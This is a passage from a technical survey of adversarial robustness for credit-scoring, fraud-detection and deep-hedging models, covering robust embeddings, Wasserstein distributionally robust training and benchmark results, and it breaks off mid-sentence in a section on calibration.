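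For Niewzwaag and colleagues' loan data, the chosen features would be the six they consider open to manipulation. Two of these, the loan's purpose and the postal code, are categorical. A box that contains every purpose must include all values from 0 to 1 in each purpose column, so it also contains impossible loans with several purposes or none. The bound is looser because it has to cover those loans too.

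The lender would also have to include every field computed from an alterable one, such as the debt ratio if stated income can change. Durand reports the method's trade-offs on images, so those on loan data are unknown.

### Sensitivity penalties inside the loss

A gradient penalty adds the model's sensitivity to the quantity that training minimises:

minimise over θ the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ × (|∂ℓ/∂x₁| + … + |∂ℓ/∂xₙ|).

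An analyst would compute the same slopes in a sensitivity analysis, but here they influence the parameters. If every feature may move by ε, setting λ = ε makes the expression an estimate of the worst-case loss. This estimate assumes that the slopes stay constant across the box.

For the scorecard, the estimate is close to the true worst case. The refused applicant who would default has a loss of 0.621, and the absolute slopes add up to 1.62. With ε = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 1.62 = 0.081, which gives a penalised loss of 0.702, compared with a true worst case of 0.706.

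The estimate fails on the steep curve from the section on sensitivity analysis, where the model's output is σ(200(x − 0.44)). For a future defaulter at x = 0.40, the penalised loss is only 0.004, but moving x to 0.45 raises the actual loss to 2.13. The curve is nearly flat at 0.40, so the penalty there is tiny and does almost nothing during training to correct the steep section just beyond that point.

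Durand describes two methods that compare several points instead. Both help with catastrophic overfitting but require more computation. GradAlign encourages the gradients at an unaltered row and a randomly altered one to point the same way. ELLE takes two random rows and a mixture of them, and encourages the loss to follow a straight line between them. On the steep curve, the loss halfway between 0.40 and 0.45 is 0.05, whereas a straight line would give 1.06, so testing those three points would reveal the bend. Testing other random points could miss it, so a small penalty is not a proof.

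These penalties cannot directly train decision trees, because a tree's slope is zero almost everywhere. The next method uses a neural network to make the inputs safer, then passes them to the trees.

### Universal robust embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a category, such as an email domain. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) learn embeddings in a neural network and reuse them in tree models. They assign a cost to each change a fraudster makes and give the fraudster a budget, as in the earlier cost-based work on fraud.

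The method allows mixtures of categories so that it can search by gradient. If switching to a different card type costs 20 dollars and the budget is 10, the search may use half of the old type and half of the new one. A fraudster cannot mix categories, but the allowed mixtures include every real change within the budget. Training then alternates between adjusting the network's later layers on unaltered payments and adjusting the embeddings on altered ones, so that robustness has to come from the embeddings.

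A tree can place a threshold between two almost identical numbers, so close embeddings alone do not protect it. The researchers therefore group close embeddings and replace each one with its group's average. They also sort numerical features into ten bins so that they can treat them as categories. They then train the trees in the ordinary way with standard software.

If two email domains end up with the same embedding, the trees receive identical inputs for both, so switching between them provably cannot change the decision. The paper does not count such certificates and reports only accuracy against a graph search for affordable changes.

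All three datasets concern fraud. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, BAF contains bank account applications, and the dataset called Credit contains simulated card payments, not loans. The researchers balanced the classes, so giving every case the same answer would be 50 per cent accurate. These are the results in per cent:

| Data and budget | Model | Ordinary inputs: clean | Under attack | Robust embeddings: clean | Under attack |
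|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| | LightGBM | 81.2 | 53.9 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| | CatBoost | 76.5 | 51.1 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| BAF, $1 | Random forest | 72.3 | 42.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| | LightGBM | 74.1 | 49.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| | CatBoost | 74.4 | 48.2 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Credit, $100 | Random forest | 78.0 | 55.2 | 73.4 | 66.7 |
| | LightGBM | 83.1 | 69.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
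| | CatBoost | 83.3 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 71.9 |

The method works best on IEEE-CIS, where LightGBM, a boosted tree model, gains almost 25 points under attack and loses 2 on clean payments. LightGBM also does better than the researchers' adversarially trained neural network, which scored 74.9 per cent on clean payments and 72.6 per cent under attack on the same data. The trade-off is poor on the simulated card payments, where CatBoost, another boosted tree model, gains 0.2 points under attack and loses 3.6 on clean payments.

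BAF is the closest of the three datasets to lending, but its attack budget is only one dollar. Kireev and colleagues estimate that a fake payslip costs about 10 dollars, so the attacks in the table cannot falsify the stated income, which is an important type of fraud. They cover cheaper changes, such as a different device or address. The clean accuracy of all three models still falls by 6 to 7 points.

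A further experiment on BAF used boosted stumps to test whether the embeddings and the merging are both necessary. With robust embeddings but no merging, accuracy under attack was 48.3 per cent. Moderate merging raised it to 70.9 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 74.9 to 71.6 per cent. Merging random embeddings did not help, so the gain depends on which categories the network places close together.

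The choice of network also affects accuracy. On BAF, embeddings from a transformer raised LightGBM's accuracy under attack from 67.5 to 71.4 per cent and its clean accuracy from 68.1 to 71.4 per cent.

Longer training can undo the benefit. When the researchers trained the network on IEEE-CIS with a budget of 100 dollars, accuracy under attack rose from 51.5 per cent after one pass through the data to 61.2 after 15, then fell to 52.1 after 30. They call this catastrophic overfitting. In response, they trained for fewer passes. A bank would need to track accuracy under attack throughout training to notice the drop.

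On IEEE-CIS, where the fraudster can change only three categorical fields, a bank could test every combination the fraudster can afford on the trained trees. This would replace the 78.5 per cent upper bound for LightGBM with the exact robust accuracy for the chosen costs and budget.

### Explanation-guided defence

SHAP is a widely used method that explains a prediction by dividing its difference from the average prediction among the features. In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues use SHAP to defend credit-risk models on peer-to-peer lending platforms, the type of business that the Lending Club data come from. In principle, a defence can use SHAP values to flag applications with unusual explanations, or to choose which features to alter during adversarial training.

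The scorecard reveals a weakness in both uses. Suppose its three features are independent and average 0.5, so the average score is −0.05. The SHAP values are:

| Application | Income | Debt ratio | Card utilisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.40, 0.50, 0.30) | −0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Altered (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.125 | 0.025 |

An honest applicant at (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) has the same SHAP values as the altered application, so a detector that uses only these values cannot tell the two apart. It can catch careless attacks that produce strange combinations, but it misses an attacker who imitates a real borrower.

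Choosing features by their SHAP values can also go wrong. The debt ratio has a SHAP value of 0 in the original application because it equals the average, although the model does use it. A lender that protected only income and card utilisation would find that changing these two features can raise the score by at most 0.125 at ε = 0.05, and would conclude that the refusal is safe. Lowering the debt ratio as well adds another 0.05, which is enough for the application to be approved.

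### Bracketing robust accuracy

A hybrid model's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. To measure these bounds, an analyst has to run a verifier and a strong attack on the same finished model, with the same test cases and perturbation set.

Melis and colleagues report both figures for their AD-CERT student on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The verifier αβ-CROWN certified 65.08 per cent of the images, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 68.39 per cent. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between those two numbers. The test set has 10,000 images, which fall into four groups:

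| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 6,508 |
| Correct, with neither a certificate nor a known failure | 331 |
| Correct until attacked | 1,082 |
| Wrong without any alteration | 2,079 |

More computing time or a better attack could settle some of the 331 undecided images, but could not move robust accuracy outside the bracket.

The adversarially trained teacher is more accurate than the student both under attack (72.41 per cent) and on clean images (88.67 per cent, compared with the student's 79.21). But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the researchers put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are a small sample, and if they are typical, the verifier might still certify up to about a quarter of the test set. Even then, the teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 25 to 72 per cent,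 so these tests do not show which model is more robust.

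## Hedging models: robustness to changed market distributions

An analyst can test a loan or payment model by checking whether its single decision on a case stays the same when the input changes. A hedging network makes a series of trades, and its quality depends on its losses over many possible price paths.

Suppose a bank has sold a call option with a strike of 100 on an asset that now costs 100. The network buys 0.5 units of the asset. The price rises to 110, and the network raises its holding to 0.8. The price then falls to 105 and the option expires. The bank owes the buyer 5 and has gained 0.5 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 on its holdings, so it loses 4 before counting the premium the buyer paid.

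If the middle price had been 112 and the network had made the same trades, the bank would still owe 5, but its trades would gain only 0.5 × 12 − 0.8 × 7 = 0.4, leaving a loss of 4.6. The network buys after a rise, so it holds more when the price then falls, and larger swings cost the bank money even if the final price stays the same.

### Conditional value at risk

A bank that hedges cares most about its worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95 per cent level is the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses. If ten equally likely paths give losses of 1, 2, ..., 10, CVaR at the 80 per cent level is the average of the two largest losses, 9 and 10, which is 9.5.

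Training needs a loss for each path, and an equivalent formula supplies one:

CVaR = minimum over m of the average of { m + max(L − m, 0) / (1 − α) },

where L is the loss on a path and α is the level. In the example, α is 0.8 and m = 8 gives the minimum. Eight paths contribute 8 each, and the other two contribute 13 and 18, which again averages 9.5. The training software treats m as one more parameter and minimises an ordinary average.

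### From an altered record to a changed market

The main threat to a hedge is that the market departs from the simulated training paths, for example by becoming more volatile. CVaR describes a whole collection of paths, so the analyst has to ask how bad CVaR can become when the distribution of those paths changes.

The Wasserstein distance measures such a change. It matches the paths of one distribution μ with those of another, η, in the way that requires the least movement:

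W_p(μ, η) = ( minimum over all matchings of the average of d(X, X′)ᵖ )^(1/p).

Here X is a path from μ, X′ is its match from η, and d(X, X′) is the distance between them, for example the largest price difference on any date. The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within that distance of μ:

B_δ(μ) = { η : W_p(μ, η) ≤ δ }.

The ball is an ambiguity set, which serves the same purpose as the perturbation set for a single loan. With p = 2 and δ = 1, it allows every path to move by 1. It also allows one path in a hundred to move by 10 while the others stay fixed, because the root mean square movement is still 1. A box of radius 1 around each path would rule out that rare large move. As p increases, large moves count more toward δ, and in the limit the ball allows only what the box allows.

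### Turning sensitivity into an attack

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks hopeless, because there are infinitely many. For small radii, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove a simple approximation. If V(δ) is the worst average loss in the ball and the loss is smooth enough, then

V(δ) ≈ V(0) + Υ × δ, with Υ = ( average of ‖g‖^q )^(1/q).

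Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prices on a path, ‖g‖ is its size, and q = p/(p − 1). When p = 2, q = 2 and Υ is the root mean square of ‖g‖. If d is the largest price difference on any date, ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

In the two-day hedge, the loss rises by 0.3, the difference between the two holdings, for each unit increase in the middle price. It rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the final price, because the bank owes one more unit but gains only 0.8 from its holding. Adding the two gives a gradient size of 0.5. In practice, the network also changes its second holding when the middle price changes, which raises or lowers the slope for that price. A network that reacts sharply to small price changes tends to have a large gradient.

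The same calculation also gives the worst case. For two equally likely paths with gradient sizes of 1 and 7, Υ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. With δ = 0.1, moving both paths by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.4. Moving them in proportion to their gradients, by 0.02 and 0.14, uses the same budget but raises the average loss by 0.5, which is Υ × δ. Within each path, every price moves up or down according to the sign of its slope, as in the fast gradient sign method.

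With CVaR at the 95 per cent level, the attack moves only about one path in twenty, because paths with a loss below m have a gradient of zero. If the paths it moves have equally large gradients, each moves by about 4.5 times δ.

Bartl and colleagues also apply the result to the price of a call option in the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices. For an asset priced at 1, a strike of 1.2, a volatility of 20 per cent and one year to expiry, the option costs about 0.0215 and Υ is about 0.36. A ball of radius 0.01, or 1 per cent of today's price, therefore raises the worst-case price by about 0.0036, or 17 per cent. The analyst gets this figure without choosing which parameter might be wrong.

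The paper also shows that, for a small ball, the worst-case loss of the best ordinary hedge rises at the same rate as that of the best robust hedge. If several ordinary hedges tie for best, this holds for the least sensitive of them. Re-optimising against the ball therefore brings no first-order gain. Robust training can bring a sizeable benefit only if the ball is larger or ordinary training did not reach the best hedge.

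The attack also has an unrealistic advantage because it calculates slopes from the complete path. An altered price on day 5 can therefore depend on what happens on day 20, which is impossible in a real market. Bartl and Wiesel (2022), in *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems in adapted Wasserstein distance*, analyse problems with several trading dates using a version of the distance that accounts for the order in which information arrives. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the analysis beyond the first-order term. The two hedging studies below use the ordinary distance and the first-order result.

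### Training on altered price paths

In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon turn the formula into an attack on hedging networks. Their strongest version takes 20 small steps. Each step adjusts every path's direction of movement and share of the budget, then scales the moves back to the allowed radius.

They first attacked an ordinary network trained on the Heston model, which simulates prices whose volatility also varies at random. The network's CVaR, excluding the premium, was 1.93 on unaltered paths. When the attack changed only prices, CVaR rose to 2.45 at δ = 0.1, 4.58 at 0.3 and 8.07 at 0.5. For δ below 0.1, the attack barely changed the covariances between prices on different dates and changed their autocorrelations by less than 0.005. A bank that compared its simulator with the market only on those statistics would probably miss a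 shift that damages the hedge.

For adversarial training, the researchers trained each Heston network normally for 300 passes through the data. They then added the loss on freshly altered paths for another 400, while the comparison networks had 700 ordinary passes. They chose the radius, and the weight on unaltered paths, on a validation set no larger than the training set. The test set had a million new paths from the same model. These are the average CVaRs:

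| Training paths | Ordinary training | Attack on prices | Radius chosen for that attack | Attack on prices and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.96 | 0.3 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 2.11 |
| 50,000 | 1.977 | 1.971 | 0.03 | 1.971 |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 | 0.01 | 1.947 |

Adversarial training cuts CVaR by more than half with 5,000 paths but makes almost no difference with 100,000, where the chosen radius is tiny. This fits the result of Bartl and colleagues, since a well-trained network has little to gain from adversarial training over a small ball. Doubling the data from 5,000 to 10,000 paths helps an ordinary network almost as much as adversarial training does. A bank with a simulator can produce more paths, and adversarial training takes about ten times as much computation, so the gain on small samples is not a strong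 reason for such a bank to use it.

Generating more paths does not correct an inaccurate simulator, so He, Sutter and Gonon also tested the networks on 100 versions of the Heston model, with every parameter changed by up to 10 per cent. The results followed the same pattern. A network trained with δ = 0.1 on 100,000 paths had a CVaR of 1.98 without an attack and 4.32 under an attack at δ = 0.5. The researchers report that it did slightly worse than an ordinary network on unaltered paths but much better under strong attacks.

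He, Sutter and Gonon also used real share prices of Apple, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway, Google and Microsoft. They fitted a simple price model to data up to March 2020, trained networks on simulated paths, and tested them on 300 real 30-day windows up to September 2021. They measured entropic risk, which penalises large losses exponentially. When the price model had fixed parameters, adversarial training lowered the risk for all five shares, from 0.327 to 0.189 for Microsoft and from 0.261 to 0.240 for Google. When the parameters were drawn at random from historical ranges, adversarial training raised the risk for all five. They suggest that the historical ranges were out of date.

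The 300 windows overlap heavily. Only about a dozen non-overlapping windows would fit in the period, which covers the pandemic and the recovery that followed, so the 300 amount to far fewer independent tests.

### Recency weights and two budgets

A hedging model trained on old data can perform poorly for several reasons, which *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) treats separately. Old paths may no longer be relevant, some kinds of path may be too common or too rare in the data, and future paths may differ from all those in the data.

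Recency weights deal with relevance. Each past path n gets a fixed weight wₙ, and the weights add up to 1. Two numbers describe the choice:

effective sample size: N_eff = 1 / (w₁² + … + w_N²),

exposure to drift: D = ( Σ wₙ × (N − n + 1)ᵖ )^(1/p).

The term N − n + 1 counts the periods between path n and the next, unknown period. With five paths, equal weights and p = 2, N_eff is 5 and D is 3.3. Using only the latest two paths gives the bank more relevant data (D falls to 1.6) but less of it (N_eff falls to 2). The weights that minimize the paper's error bound decrease with a path's age and are zero beyond a certain age.

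The adversary then gets two budgets. The transport budget ε lets it move paths, as in the earlier attack. The reweighting budget τ lets it multiply the weight of each path by a factor aₙ, provided that the new weights still add up to 1 and

Σ wₙ × (aₙ ln aₙ − aₙ + 1) ≤ τ.

A separate budget for reweighting is useful because raising the probability of a crash uses up much of the distance that a Wasserstein ball allows. The extra probability has to be moved from ordinary paths, which lie far from the crash.

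Schneider and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, the worst-case loss is

V(ε, τ) ≈ average loss + Υ × ε + σ × √(2τ).

Υ is the sensitivity to moved paths, now calculated with the recency weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the loss across paths. Transport therefore raises the expected loss most when small changes to a path change its loss sharply, while reweighting raises it most when losses differ widely between paths.

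Suppose the two paths with gradient sizes of 1 and 7 have losses of 1 and 3. The average loss is 2, σ is 1 and Υ is 5. With τ = 0.02, the adversary can raise the probability of the worse path from 50 to about 60 per cent, which adds 0.2 to the average loss. With ε = 0.1, moving the paths adds 0.5, so the formula gives 2.7. If the losses are linear, an adversary that reweights and moves the paths can raise the average loss to about 2.75, because reweighting makes the steeper path more probable. The formula leaves out this interaction, which is negligible only when both budgets are small.

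The training method, WRAP, first raises the weights of high-loss paths and then moves the paths along their gradients. Like other adversarial training, it repeats this attack after each update of the network. With τ = 0 and equal weights, the attack reduces to the one-step attack of He, Sutter and Gonon.

### Results in a drifting simulated market

Schneider and colleagues simulated a Heston market that changes over eight consecutive blocks of 4,000 paths. The annual upward trend in the price rises from 0 to 20 per cent, and the long-run variance from 0.04 to 0.16, which doubles volatility from 20 to 40 per cent. The networks trained on the first five blocks. The researchers used the sixth to choose the recency weights and the budgets, and the last two as "near-future" and "far-future" tests. These are averages over five training runs, with CVaR at the 95 per cent level:

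| Weights | Training | Near-future CVaR | Far-future CVaR | Far-future mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| | Reweighting only | 7.24 | 8.13 | −4.56 |
| | Transport only | 7.05 | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| | Both | 6.64 | 7.27 | −4.57 |
| Recency | Ordinary | 7.74 | 8.71 | −4.53 |
| | Reweighting only | 7.10 | 7.92 | −4.55 |
| | Transport only | 6.98 | 7.77 | −4.59 |
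| | Both | 6.60 | 7.22 | −4.58 |

With equal weights, using both budgets lowers far-future CVaR by 19 per cent, from 8.99 to 7.27, and reduces mean profit by only 0.04. Recency weights lower CVaR by about 3 per cent under ordinary training. When added to both budgets, they lower it only from 7.27 to 7.22, well within the variation of about 0.19 between runs. Recency weights also reduce trading by roughly a quarter, but the CVaR figures do not include any savings from this because the tests have no trading costs.

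The benefit of each budget depends on the market. In an unchanging Heston market, the budget selected in validation was transport alone, which reduced CVaR by 2.4 per cent, and reweighting did not help. In the changing market with a trading cost of 0.5 per cent, transport alone made CVaR worse. Using both budgets still gave the best result, but the far-future improvement shrank to 6.6 per cent.

The test's design favours adversarial training. Schneider and colleagues observe that the moved paths mainly have larger price swings, and the simulated future also has larger swings. Swings had already grown in the validation block when the researchers chose the budgets. The table therefore shows that the method works when volatility keeps rising, but not how much the extra caution would cost if the market calmed down.

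### Models fitted to five stocks

A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers used the same five shares as He, Sutter and Gonon and fitted separate price models to data from 2008–2019 for training, 2020–2023 for validation and 2024–2025 for testing. All price paths, even those used for testing, came from these models. The option's payout depended on the average price over 30 trading days, and the researchers again measured hedging performance by entropic risk. They trained each network either on a model with fixed parameters or on one that drew a new set of historical parameter estimates at every step.

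The table gives the test risk for ordinary training and for the best adversarial training with non-zero budgets. An asterisk means that ordinary training did better on the validation data, so a bank following the procedure would have used no adversary:

| Stock | Fixed: ordinary | Fixed: adversarial | Varying: ordinary | Varying: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.258 | 0.261* | 0.288 | 0.267 |
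| Amazon | 0.289 | 0.294* | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.167* |
| Google | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.339 | 0.302 |
| Microsoft | 0.213 | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.208 |

The procedure lowered risk in six of the ten comparisons, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. In the three unchanged cases, validation rejected an adversary that would have made the hedge worse, so adversarial training itself helped in six cases and hurt in four. Mean profit was lower in all six cases where it helped, and in three of them the reduction in risk was no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary training runs.

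Four of the five shares were less volatile in the test period than in the training period. Google was the exception, and its result improved the most, from 0.339 to 0.302. We would expect this if the attack mainly prepares a network for larger price swings, although Microsoft's result also improved in a calmer market.

The evidence on adversarial training with simulators whose parameters vary is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that it helped for four of the five shares, while He, Sutter and Gonon found that it raised the risk for all five on the 300 real windows. But in the latter study, with 100,000 training paths, it lowered the risk for all five on new paths from the same simulator, and on a single real price path per share, starting in March 2020, it improved the result for three. Schneider and colleagues tested only on simulated paths, which may explain part of the difference.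 The simulators also differed. He, Sutter and Gonon drew each parameter separately from a range, which can produce combinations that never occurred, while Schneider and colleagues drew complete sets of parameter estimates.

### The coverage theorem and the trained hedge

Schneider and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the next period. It assumes that the past paths are independent, that the possible paths lie within a bounded region, and that the market drifts slowly. More exactly, it must be possible to turn the distribution of each period into that of the next without moving any path by more than ϱ. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the next period's distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball around the weighted data with radius

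D × ϱ + ( c₂ × N_eff^(−ν) + √( ln(1/β) / (c₁ × N_eff) ) )^(1/p).

The first term accounts for drift and the second for limited data. When the ball contains next period's distribution, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on next period's expected loss. This holds for every hedging network at once, including one the bank chose after seeing the data. With the CVaR loss, this worst-case loss is also an upper bound on next period's CVaR.

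A bank must know ϱ to use the theorem, but it can only estimate how fast markets change. Overlapping windows from a single price history would not satisfy the independence assumption. The theorem gives no values for c₂ and ν, but the proof gives c₁, which is enough to calculate a lower bound on the ball's radius. With p = 2, 20,000 equally weighted paths and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is at least 9 per cent of the greatest distance between any two possible paths, even without drift. If prices can lie anywhere between 0 and 300, a ball of that radius allows every path to move by about 28.

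For the training runs, the researchers chose ε and τ by their results on the validation data rather than using this radius. They state no probability that a budget that worked well on one block of paths will cover the next. They acknowledge this and propose deriving ε from the theorem in future work.

The training also did not compute the worst case over a ball, because it used the first-order attack. The proof that this attack is accurate applies as both budgets shrink to zero, but the researchers used validation to choose τ, which gave 0.6 with equal weights and 1.0 with recency weights. Even τ = 0.6 allows a large change, since reweighting reduced the effective sample size of the 4,000 validation paths to about 691. The researchers had to replace the reweighting rule in their proof with an exponential one, because the original could not use up such a large budget. They also gave unaltered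 paths half the weight in the loss. The trained hedge therefore has good test results but no computed certificate.

A Lipschitz bound could supply the missing upper limit. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant of Λ, the worst average loss in a ball of radius δ is at most the average loss on the data plus Λ × δ. But CVaR at the 95 per cent level multiplies slopes by 20, so even if the trading loss never changed by more than 0.5 per unit, Λ would be 10. A radius of 1 would then add 10 to the bound, which is more than the far-future CVaR in the simulated test.

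### Price-prediction models

A price-prediction model forecasts returns but does not choose trades. The formula from Bartl and colleagues also applies to networks that predict numbers. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to an input is twice the prediction error times the slope of the forecast, so an attack concentrates on days when the model's error is large and its forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Schneider and colleagues cite 2005 work by Stărică and Granger on how the behaviour of stock returns changes over time, and a 2025 paper by Capponi and colleagues on the trade-off between such changes and model complexity in return prediction. A complex model needs many observations, but a market has only one price history, so getting more of them means using older data that may no longer reflect current behaviour. Recency weights try to balance the same conflict. Hedging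 results do not transfer directly to predictors, because a hedge can be made less sensitive by changing its holdings, while a predictor can be made less sensitive only by reacting less to its inputs, and it may then lose any small signal they contain.

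## The cost in accuracy, calibration and money

Applicants cannot change a model's prediction by altering a feature it does not use, but the model also loses whatever that feature revealed about honest applicants. Suppose half of a lender's applicants report a permanent job, and 10 per cent of them default. The other half report temporary work, and 30 per cent of them default. If the lender trains the model not to use this field because nobody verifies it, the model predicts a 20 per cent risk for every applicant in both groups.

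### The theoretical trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that clean and robust accuracy can conflict even in a simple setting. In a version of that setting for loans, each borrower has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and points to the right outcome for 95 per cent of borrowers. Each weak feature is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.3 for borrowers who will repay and −0.3 for those who will default.

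A model that adds up the weak features is right 99.87 per cent of the time, because the sum for a borrower who will repay averages 30 with a standard deviation of 10. But an adversary who can move every feature by 0.6 shifts that average to −30, and accuracy falls to 0.13 per cent. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because a move of 0.6 cannot change the feature's sign.

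No model can combine the two advantages. After the attack, a good borrower usually has a favourable strong feature and unfavourable weak ones. So does an unattacked defaulter whose strong feature is wrong. The two groups have exactly the same distribution, so a model cannot distinguish them. Without an attack, the strong and weak features point to different outcomes for 5 per cent of borrowers, and a model with 99 per cent clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the features conflict for 95 per cent of borrowers, and the strong feature is now correct. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent.

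The result assumes that both outcomes are equally common, that the features are independent once the outcome is known, and that the adversary can move all the weak features at once by twice their average. It holds however much data is available, so collecting data on more loans would not help.

### When the cost is small or negative

The last assumption, that the adversary can alter every weak feature, rarely holds in lending. If an applicant can alter only six of the 100 weak features, their average sum falls from 30 to 26.4. The model that adds up the weak features is still right 99.6 per cent of the time without any special training, so robustness requires no trade-off in this case.

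In other cases, adversarial training lowers accuracy because data is limited. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reports that, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the difference in error on unaltered images between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. This suggests that the trade-off could disappear with unlimited data. The difference shrinks because altered examples, even with correct labels, can change how a model fills in the gaps between examples, and a large dataset has fewer gaps. A lender with a million loans may therefore lose less accuracy than one with a thousand.

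Adversarial training can improve clean performance because it acts as regularisation. For example, a logistic regression might start with all its weights at zero and be trained on equal numbers of repaid and defaulted loans. If every feature may move by ε, adversarial training gives a feature a nonzero weight only if its average differs between the two groups by more than 2ε, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.05.

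Loan outcomes are noisy, since one of two identical borrowers may lose a job and default. In a sample of 500 repaid and 500 defaulted loans, the average of a useless feature with a standard deviation of 0.25 will typically differ by about 0.016 between the groups by chance. Ordinary training gives this feature some weight, while adversarial training gives it none. But adversarial training also gives no weight to a useful feature whose average really differs by 0.08. Whether clean performance rises or falls depends on which kind of feature is more common.

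### TabularBench on credit data

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, compare defences across more than 200 models, enough to look for patterns. Their benchmark uses five datasets, which cover credit scoring, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware and survival in intensive care. The credit data are the 1.22 million Lending Club loans from the researchers' earlier study of the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), with 28 features and 9 rules linking them. The benchmark also uses CAA, with the same Euclidean limit of 0.5 as that study.

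The researchers trained the same five networks in 14 ways each, using ordinary or adversarial training on either real data alone or real data mixed with one of six kinds of artificial data. Five kinds came from generators, which are models that learn to imitate the real rows. The sixth, Cutmix, combines half the features of one loan with half the features of another that had the same outcome. Training batches with artificial data contained equal numbers of real and artificial rows, but all test loans were real.

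What the benchmark labels "accuracy" on the credit data is again default recall. The table adds AUC and ordinary accuracy on clean data. TVAE is one of the generators:

| Network | Training | Clean recall (%) | Recall under attack (%) | Clean AUC | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Ordinary | 69.5 | 7.9 | 0.717 | 63.3 |
| | Adversarial | 73.9 | 70.3 | 0.711 | 59.0 |
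| | Adversarial, TVAE | 68.7 | 66.5 | 0.702 | 62.0 |
| RLN | Ordinary | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.719 | 64.1 |
| | Adversarial | 69.5 | 63.0 | 0.716 | 62.8 |
| | Adversarial, TVAE | 67.0 | 64.3 | 0.708 | 63.5 |
| VIME | Ordinary | 67.0 | 2.4 | 0.714 | 64.5 |
| | Adversarial | 65.5 | 10.4 | 0.713 | 65.1 |
| | Adversarial, TVAE | 67.8 | 66.1 | 0.705 | 62.8 |
| STG | Ordinary | 66.4 | 53.6 | 0.709 | 64.6 |
| | Adversarial | 15.6 | 12.1 | 0.679 | 78.8 |
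| | Adversarial, TVAE | 68.9 | 67.8 | 0.706 | 62.5 |
| TabNet | Ordinary | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.722 | 65.6 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.656 | 79.9 |

For TabTransformer and RLN, adversarial training alone raised recall under attack by more than 60 points and lowered clean AUC by at most 0.006. VIME and STG also needed artificial data to perform well on both measures. With TVAE rows added, all four networks reached a recall of 64 to 68 per cent under attack, and their clean AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.015. No defence worked well for TabNet. The adversarially trained version had the highest clean accuracy in the table because it approved every loan.

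Another TabNet model, trained adversarially with artificial rows from the GOGGLE generator, flagged every loan as a default, so its recall was 100 per cent with or without an attack. Its clean accuracy was only 20 per cent, yet a ranking by recall under attack would put it first. The public leaderboard has the same problem. In a 2024 screenshot, the top STG model for botnet traffic caught 98.3 per cent of malicious connections under attack, but only 1.3 per cent of the connections it flagged were malicious.

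Simonetto and colleagues report that, on the credit data, the correlation between clean performance and performance under attack rises from 0.15 with ordinary training to 0.76 with adversarial training. Both are measured as recall, which rises when a model flags more loans. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect how readily each model flags a loan rather than how well it recognises defaults.

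A lender that currently uses boosted trees would also lose some accuracy by changing to a network. XGBoost, a widely used boosted tree model, had a clean AUC of 0.723 on the same data. Moving to the adversarially trained RLN would lower that by 0.007, with 0.003 of the drop due to adversarial training and the rest to the change of model.

In later work, Zeng and colleagues tested a simpler defence, which clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average. On Lending Club, the score under attack stayed at 0.105, compared with 0.316 after adversarial training. On two fraud datasets, clipping lowered the score, from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated payments. When an attack makes small changes to ordinary values, almost none of them are extreme enough to be clipped.

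### Calibration and expected loss under attack

AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers, but lenders also use the predicted probabilities to set interest rates and reserves. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 10 per cent of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10 per cent default. Expected calibration error groups borrowers by their predictions and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, giving larger groups more weight. The expected loss on a loan is

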